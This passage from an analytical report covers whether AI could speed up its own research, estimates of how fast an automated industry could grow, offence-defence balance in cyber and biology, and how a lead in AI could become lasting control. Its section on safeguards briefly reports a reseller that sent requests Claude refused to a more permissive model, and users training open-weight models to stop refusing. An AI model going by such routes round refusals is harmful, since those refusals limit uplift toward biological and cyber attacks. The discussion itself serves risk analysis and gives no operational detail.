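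A return to the old pace would strongly favour a one-time gain. A steady pace would be harder to interpret, because as improvements get harder to find, AI's help might have to keep growing just to maintain that pace. A further doubling would favour the loop, unless companies had simply bought chips faster, which is a real possibility. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, so the pace could rise even if the software loop were no stronger.

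The most convincing evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would therefore be progress that kept accelerating even though growth in training and experimental compute did not. Each improvement would come a few months after a company began using a better model internally. The acceleration should also appear at other companies and in harder tests. If models that had not seen a new human method went from achieving 15 per cent of its gain to achieving most of it, AI would be contributing ideas as well as code. If index scores rose sharply but agents still failed at open-ended projects, AI would more likely have improved rapidly in a narrower range of tasks that are easy to check.

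## How fast industry could grow on Earth and beyond it

An industrial explosion depends not only on faster AI research but also on how quickly mines, factories and power stations can be used to build more of the same. Government statistics contain much of the data needed to estimate this. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) used American figures to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

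### Binder's calculation

The calculation uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They list what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder takes about 400 industries from the 2017 tables and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Its growth rate g then satisfies

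x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the yearly output of each industry. A represents the materials and services that production uses up, D represents the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B represents the buildings and machines needed for each dollar of yearly output. Whatever output is left after materials and replacements goes into new capacity. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate, g, that such a system can sustain.

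In an invented economy with a single industry, each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of the industry's own product, requires 5 cents of spending on replacements and needs 75 cents' worth of machines. The remaining 45 cents buys enough machines for another 60 cents of yearly output, so output grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

Real economies grow far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also make the workers, reinvesting much more would be profitable.

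Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. The table shows the series' growth rates converted to doubling times in months, for factories that keep today's hours and for those that run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

| Each row adds to the one above | Today's hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 |
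| Robots and chips replace workers | 15 | 11 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 |
| Equipment takes a month to start producing, buildings six months | 18 | 14 |
| People consume about half of what could be reinvested | 36 | 26 |

Labour costs have little effect on how fast industry could grow. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works day and night and replaces about four people, controlled by chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, output would still double in just over two years at today's operating hours, before accounting for the complications discussed later.

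Raw materials would get more expensive, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Copper is the hardest case among the main metals. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be digging ore close to the grade below which extraction needs at least a hundred times as much energy, though aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had quadrupled. Energy is the tightest limit if the economy gives up fossil fuels. Today's solar plants take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An economy that ran on them would need about 17 months to double, even if nobody consumed anything and building took no time.

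The estimate is weakest on computer chips. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that chip-making, a very complex industry with long lead times, could become the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, but says he has not investigated in detail and that the tables could obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. That is possible because the data on capital cover only about 70 broad industries, so the model treats a chip factory as needing no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics maker. The model also would not show that a single missing machine can stop a production line, however little the machine costs.

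Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Production methods would change if labour were nearly free. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Offices, canteens and payroll departments would disappear. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

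Yearly doubling would not start as soon as AGI arrived, because today's economy makes too little of what such growth requires. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output and would have to rise to about 17 per cent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output, the series' best single measure of the economy's size, first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. These figures assume that the economy saves half its income and that new equipment takes six months to start producing.

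Vasco Grilo (2026), sharing the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. He is right, because the model assumes full automation and an ideal planner who directs investment. It can't be used to predict when robots will be able to do all manual work or whether their owners will want ever more factories. Binder himself says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. But he does answer the narrower objection that factories could not multiply quickly even with unlimited labour.

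### The fastest growth so far

Real growth has come close to the first stage of Binder's transition, but not to the later ones.

| Case | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| American output per person, long-run average | 2% | 35 years |
| China, sustained during its boom | 10% | 7 years |
| China, best single years | 15% | 5 years |
| United States, 1941–43 | 18% | 4 years |
| Binder's transition, first doubling of energy output | 17% | 4.3 years |
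| Binder's transition, second doubling | 35% | 2.3 years |

The American war economy is the closest precedent for a deliberate change in what a country makes. Its factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 86,000 in 1943, so production doubled roughly every 11 months. But aircraft plants could draw on the rest of the economy for metal, machine tools and workers, many of whom had been unemployed since the Depression. The economy as a whole grew much more slowly, and its growth fell sharply in 1944. China's boom lasted longer, but China could import machines and methods already developed elsewhere.

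Robot production is growing quickly from a small base. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. At that rate, the total would double in eight years. Humanoid robot numbers are growing much faster, but estimates vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432 per cent on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives other counts from 19,100 to more than 30,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry body's figure of over 40,000 for China alone.

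In Binder's transition, the robot population passes 20 million after about four years. If production started at 50,000 humanoids a year and doubled annually, the total would reach 20 million in between eight and nine years. If production grew fivefold each year, it would take under five. Fivefold growth is much easier from 50,000 than from 5 million, and shipment numbers do not measure how much useful work the robots do. People still build the robots, so today's growth is not yet evidence of machines reproducing themselves.

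### Objections to explosive growth

Economists usually define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. Davidson (2021) argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that such growth was plausible this century because AI could restore an old feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restart it, since their number could grow with output.

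The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed that report and found 30 per cent growth very unlikely. Davidson had noted that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, and might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a shaky estimate of ancient growth, and that growth has historically risen by only about three percentage points. Davidson accepted part of this, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 per cent growth with the same reasoning. Neither argument is strong without an explanation of what drives growth, and the more useful part of their exchange is about what would hold it back.

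Jones thinks shortages of a few things would limit growth. In 2018 a single combine harvester in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent because corn became so cheap. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. The same weak links appear in the case for slow change. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50 per cent if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Davidson used a different standard value for how easily one task can make up for another, and got a fourfold increase.

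*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a formula that also lets workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. With Davidson's value, the formula gives an eightfold increase. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year expands fourfold in a little over five years and eightfold in about eight, so a short explosion could happen even with permanent weak links if automation came fast enough. Jones eventually said that a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth.

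Physical limits do not seem tight enough to prevent a short period of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow at least a hundredfold before the world runs short of energy or land. At 30 per cent a year, that would take about 17 years. They are less confident about unknown bottlenecks. Extrapolating from past accelerations gives a 40 per cent chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, but they think the chance of one blocking explosive growth is much lower.

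A more serious objection is that automation could be slow. If robotics proves very hard, the gains could take generations to arrive, and a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years is only 12 per cent growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. That reply is not enough by itself, because a 10,000-fold increase that takes longer than 35 years averages less than 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Their better reply is that removing the last bottlenecks brings the largest gains, so growth would be concentrated near the end of the transition.

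Unreliable AI could have a similar effect by keeping people in many jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu think it could plausibly prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks still needed people and other work could not easily substitute for those tasks. They consider both conditions pessimistic.

Politics might slow growth more than physics does. Jones observes that most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, often because of bad government, and he expects displaced workers and owners of old equipment to resist. Davidson and Binder both reply that one permissive country would be enough for fast growth, because states compete with each other. Erdil and Besiroglu add that Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the industrial revolution, but smugglers defeated the ban. A permissive country today would need advanced chips, though, and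 only a few companies can make them, so an agreement among the countries that host those companies could hold for longer than Britain's ban did. Erdil and Besiroglu judge regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which seems overconfident for the first decade or two, though more reasonable over a century.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts steel, electricity and machines, while Jones focuses mainly on GDP per person, which gives little weight to anything that becomes very cheap. A country could double its industrial output every year while its citizens' measured income rose much more slowly. That would disappoint consumers but still transform the military balance, since a country two years ahead would have four times the industrial output of its rival. Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy so many goods. Owners would have no reason to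 let their machines multiply if nobody wanted the extra output, but arms races are one source of demand.

### What it would take to build in space

Growth beyond Earth depends at first on rockets. SpaceX has charged about $70 million for a launch of its Falcon 9 rocket, which can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit when the company recovers the booster. That is about $4,000 a kilogram. The world put roughly 2,000 tonnes into orbit in 2024, most of it on SpaceX rockets.

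Data centres are the most prominent proposal for heavy industry in orbit, because sunlight there is nearly continuous. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one advanced Nvidia chip in November 2025. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Google estimated that orbital data centres could compete with the energy costs of those on the ground if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it had not yet built.

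Suppose an orbital data centre needed 10 kilograms of satellite for every kilowatt. One that used a gigawatt, as the largest sites on Earth do, would weigh 10,000 tonnes, five times the mass of everything launched in 2024. Launching it would cost $40 billion at today's price and $2 billion at Google's target. Even at the target price, factories on Earth would still make the satellites. A large fleet would therefore show that launches had become cheap, but it would be much weaker evidence that industry could reproduce itself in space.

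A self-sufficient factory on the Moon would have to dig up rock, refine it, make parts, assemble and repair machines, and produce its own power equipment and chips. The Moon has plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium, but very little carbon, which many industrial processes use. The closest thing to a demonstration on another planet is an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Astronauts have printed plastic and metal parts on the International Space Station, using material brought from Earth. Nobody has made a working machine or a chip on the Moon or Mars from local rock.

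Partial self-sufficiency would help a lot at first. If a 100-tonne lunar factory could make 96 per cent of a copy of itself, each copy would need only 4 tonnes from Earth. But after ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and doubling them once more would take about 4,100 tonnes of imports, twice the mass that rockets put into orbit in 2024. So industry in space could keep growing faster than launch capacity only if it also made the last few per cent, probably chips and precision parts.

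### No sign of expanding aliens

If expansion is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg calculated, it is harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this absence is less surprising than people think. Researchers estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. They usually use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain some of them are.

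Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate this by multiplying nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is negligible. If the factors vary across their ranges instead, about one galaxy in five is empty. Using realistic uncertainties and the fact that we see no other civilisations, they put the chance that we are alone at 53–99.6 per cent for our galaxy and 39–85 per cent for the observable universe.

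Robin Hanson and three co-authors start from a different puzzle in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations ought to appear much later than ours. Their model explains our early arrival by supposing that some civilisations expand fast and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they take over, so a civilisation like ours can only appear before they get there. The paper estimates that these expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. We would not see them because they expand so fast that they would reach us soon after their light did. The explanation is ingenious, but it assumes that large-scale expansion is possible and so provides no evidence for it.

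Astronomers have also looked for the waste heat that collectors around stars would give off. Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Project Hephaistos searched about 5 million stars in our own galaxy and in 2024 reported seven candidates. Other astronomers soon found radio sources near three of them, which suggests that dusty background galaxies produced the heat. These searches suggest that civilisations capturing nearly all of a galaxy's light are very rare, but they would miss most smaller projects.

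How much seeing no one counts against expansion depends on how likely it is that anyone else exists. Suppose expansion has an even chance of being feasible, and we would certainly have noticed expanding neighbours. If there was a 50 per cent chance that nobody else had arisen within range, seeing no one should lower the chance that expansion is feasible to about 33 per cent. If there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody had, the chance should fall only to 47 per cent. The empty sky is therefore a modest reason to doubt expansion between galaxies, and hardly any reason to doubt that industry could spread across the solar system, because we could not see aliens doing that from here.

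### Early signs of physical acceleration

The earliest sign that machines were taking over the work of making more machines would probably be that the human hours needed to make each robot and its parts halved every year while production rose. Rising shipments alone could just mean that more people were building robots.

Machine tools and metals should come next. In Binder's transition, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, long before electricity does. Investors would compete for equipment and construction crews, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might hire more people. Higher prices and more factory jobs in the first years would therefore not be evidence against an industrial explosion. Investment would climb from about 18 per cent of American output now towards 40 or 50 per cent.

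Electricity use would be a slower indicator but harder to misread, because almost everything needs electricity. Growth in use of about 17 per cent a year across a large country, sustained for several years, would match the first doubling in Binder's transition. A boom in data centres could raise electricity use without automating any physical work, so use would also have to rise in steelworks, mines and factories. In space, the main indicator is the mass of working equipment made from material found there, which is still practically zero.

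## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

AI can help a thief or a bank find flaws in the bank's software, and it can help design a virus or a vaccine. So harm could fall even if AI enables many more people to attack, provided that defenders improve faster. In software, defenders could well benefit more than attackers, but only if they repair flaws much faster than they do now. In biology, the best trial found that AI gave novices at most modest help, but the trial used models that are now out of date. Biological defences also take far longer to reach people than software updates do.

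### How investment shifts the balance

Scholars of war define the offence-defence balance as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks", as quoted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). The term can also refer to how tempting attacks are, how much damage they do or how much effort they take. AI could make cyberattacks more common but less damaging, if victims recovered faster. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore questions whether an overall verdict is very useful.

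In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their result as showing that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find before anyone can use them. The number that attackers can use is then

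100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 18 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 80% | 16 | 48 |
| 95% | 5 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping attackers, however good the tools get. The example leaves out some advantages that real defenders have. A company can search its own program for flaws before selling it, and if both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever looks first.

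*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence. A large bank probably will, but a small hospital may not.

The pattern also varies between technologies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. It also suggests that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had developed with a somewhat weaker AI, in which case having the best AI would not be enough to protect people.

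### Patches and vaccines

A software company can write a patch once and send it to every customer within hours. Chan and colleagues therefore think that defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital fields, since both could move at the speed of AI. A biological virus, by contrast, copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

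AI would speed up vaccine design most, but design is already quick. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Such delays matter because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases doubled every week, there would be about 65,000 times as many after 16 weeks and a million times as many after 20. Saving four weeks in manufacturing or clinical trials would therefore matter far more than saving a few days in design.

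Some defences work without knowing which virus an attacker will use. Governments can stockpile good masks and improve the air filters in public buildings before an outbreak, which takes away much of the attacker's head start. These measures are expensive, though, and people still have to install the filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

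The contrast with software is real but easy to exaggerate. A patch protects a computer only if someone installs it, and hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that is hard to update.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models have answered written questions about virology better than experts, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

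The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

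The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

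Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. The models often made mistakes on the task that required the most technical planning, and a beginner would have difficulty noticing them.

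The trial was easier than a real attack would be because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was also harder in one respect, since participants had only eight weeks and a determined group could take years. The most important limitation is the age of the models. The trial began with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The upper estimate of 2.62 is therefore not an upper bound on what the models of December 2026 could do.

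### What the companies conclude about newer models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

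In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 treated the model as having passed CB-1, though Anthropic said it was hard to be sure. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2, because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, meaning it saved them meaningful time. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

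One result is more worrying than that verdict. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The judges could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without. This showed AI making up for much of the missing expertise, but the exercise was defensive and on paper, so it did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

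Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored somewhat higher. In one test, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without AI, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model is below CB-2. He doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance, and wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold.

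Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 in August. The old definition covered models that could "significantly help", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other kinds of help. A model that made a team of experts five times as fast without replacing any of them could have crossed the old threshold but might fall short of the new one.

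Tests of what a model can do don't show who would misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. All were working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. They are weak evidence for or against misuse by terrorists, since a company can publish only what it detects.

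### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group with money, scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of members and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo and killed nobody. One attack used a harmless strain of anthrax. Its nerve gas was deadlier, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the Tokyo attack. The gas it used in Tokyo was impure, and the attackers released it crudely and in a hurry because the cult expected a police raid.

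The cult was short of expertise, and AI would help most with that. It depended on a few specialists, who could not ask outsiders for advice without risking exposure. They could have consulted an AI without safeguards privately on almost any subject, and might have learned why their biological attacks were failing.

Judging by the trial, AI would help less with practical work, and it could not have stopped the police from closing in on Aum. Its advice could also mislead users, because Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 began with optimistic plans and revised them only when challenged. Experts therefore caught errors that less knowledgeable users carried forward. Aum's leaders did not notice that their biological weapons were harmless, so they might not have noticed an AI's mistakes either.

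A recent case outside biology fits this account. Anthropic reports that a group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to help develop a guided rocket. AI supplied much of the engineering labour, but the group still had to make the rocket work, and a test firing appears to have failed.

Aum was rich, so its case is weak evidence about poor attackers. Free expert advice would help a lone attacker much more than it would have helped a cult that could pay scientists.

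The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models and easier tasks or more time, so that more people finished. There would be strong reason for concern if people with AI succeeded three or four times as often as people without it. If many people in both groups succeeded but those with AI did no better, worry about novices should fall considerably. A rise in feasibility scores from 3 out of 10 to 7 or 8 would increase concern about skilled teams. Evidence of better defense, such as a drill showing that a country could produce and distribute a new vaccine within weeks, would be reassuring.

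### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software security flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

Attackers exploiting a steady share of a much larger number of flaws still means more attacks. If they have exploited 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. But the figures don't support the fear that attackers would exploit most of the newly discovered flaws. Many of the extra flaws may be minor, and defenders benefit when they find and repair a flaw first.

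Finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent had therefore been fixed, far below the half at which better tools could start to favour defenders in the invented example. The comparison is rough, because many of the reports are recent and attackers may never find the same flaws. Some companies also fix flaws much faster. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any previous full year. Much other software depends on a few volunteers, who now receive more reports than they can read.

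Patches also don't stop attackers who use stolen passwords or trick employees. Anthropic's misuse report describes individuals and small groups running attacks on many victims at once, which would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, a single stolen credential led to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. None of the hackers in these cases used Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common.

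In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter described a "defenders' window" in which AI could repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories have a commercial interest in this advice because they sell the AI they recommend for defence. But OpenAI acted against its commercial interest that month by slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

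### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Some flaws are in methods that many programs rely on, such as cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on two cryptographic schemes, one a deliberately weakened version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

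In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

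A weakness of this kind is present in every program that uses the algorithm correctly, so organisations have to replace the algorithm itself, as an ordinary patch cannot repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing this from several years away to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued with seven other companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft, urges everyone to make the change as soon as possible. Replacing an algorithm cannot protect encrypted data that someone has already copied and might later be able to read.

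So far this is a success for defenders, who found the weaknesses first and already had a replacement. But two companies made such discoveries independently within a few months, so a third with a similar model probably could too, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Withholding the methods gives defenders more time, though perhaps not much. The companies argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, and it makes rapid replacement even more important.

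Concern about hacking should rise if the share of flaws that attackers exploit rises well above 1.4 per cent, if attackers start using new flaws before companies can issue patches for most of them, or if AI also finds a weakness in the post-quantum standards. It should fall if maintainers begin to fix most reported flaws within weeks and large organisations replace their cryptography on schedule. The number of recorded flaws is a poor guide by itself, because it rises whether defenders are winning or losing.

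### How long safeguards can hold

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best restricted ones.

Restricted models allow more control. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two versions. Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards, is available to everyone, and Mythos is available to approved organisations. This gives defenders a head start. Safeguards can also limit the help people get. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, they confined a researcher to its weakest models. But in another, a reseller sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests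 Claude refused, and was back within days of being banned.

Safeguards also have gaps inside the companies. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations. Even perfect safeguards on the best models would work only until an unrestricted model became equally capable.

A lag of several months helps defenders more in software than in biology. A large company can repair thousands of flaws in that time, but few countries could build a vaccine factory or refit their public buildings. The lag also matters less where models are close to the limit of what is possible. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that a defender with a newer model may then have little or no advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the ability itself helps attackers more than defenders.

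Faster progress at the leading companies would not solve this, because if freely available models stayed six months behind, they would gain any particular dangerous ability sooner. It would help defenders who use the best AI by widening the capability gap. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a model six months behind is 7 points worse, and at twice that pace it is 14 points worse.

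The laboratory trial is probably a better guide to today's open-weight models than to today's restricted ones. Anthropic first released a model with its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and the trial used models of that generation with the filters off. Open-weight models have had 19 months to catch up, so they may already offer similar help, which the trial found to be modest. If they stay less than a year behind restricted models, open-weight models comparable to Mythos 5.1 will be available before the end of 2027. Unless developers keep the most dangerous biology out of the training data, those models would have abilities that Anthropic already treats as CB-1, and no company could control their use.

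Restricting every ability would also do harm, including by giving a larger advantage to insiders who might seize power. The case for openness is strongest in software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. Volunteers can't repair the human immune system in the same way, so it makes sense to be much more cautious about publishing models with strong biological abilities than about publishing good tools for finding software bugs.

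## Whether one state or a small group could gain lasting control

When access to the best AI is restricted, those who have it gain a lead, but leads have usually been temporary. Britain industrialised first, and within about a century Germany and the United States had caught up, partly by copying its methods. People who fear lasting control therefore need to explain why a lead in AI would be different.

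### How a lead could grow

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, without attacking anyone. National economies have recently doubled roughly every 30 years. If they all grow at the same steady rate, each keeps its share of world output. But if full automation made growth speed up as an economy got bigger, the largest economy would grow fastest and its share would keep rising.

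Suppose two countries follow exactly the same path, but one is a year behind. If output doubles every D years, the leader produces 2^(1/D) times as much as the follower. As growth accelerates, the two countries move down this table:

| Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 times | 51% |
| 4 years | 1.2 times | 54% |
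| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
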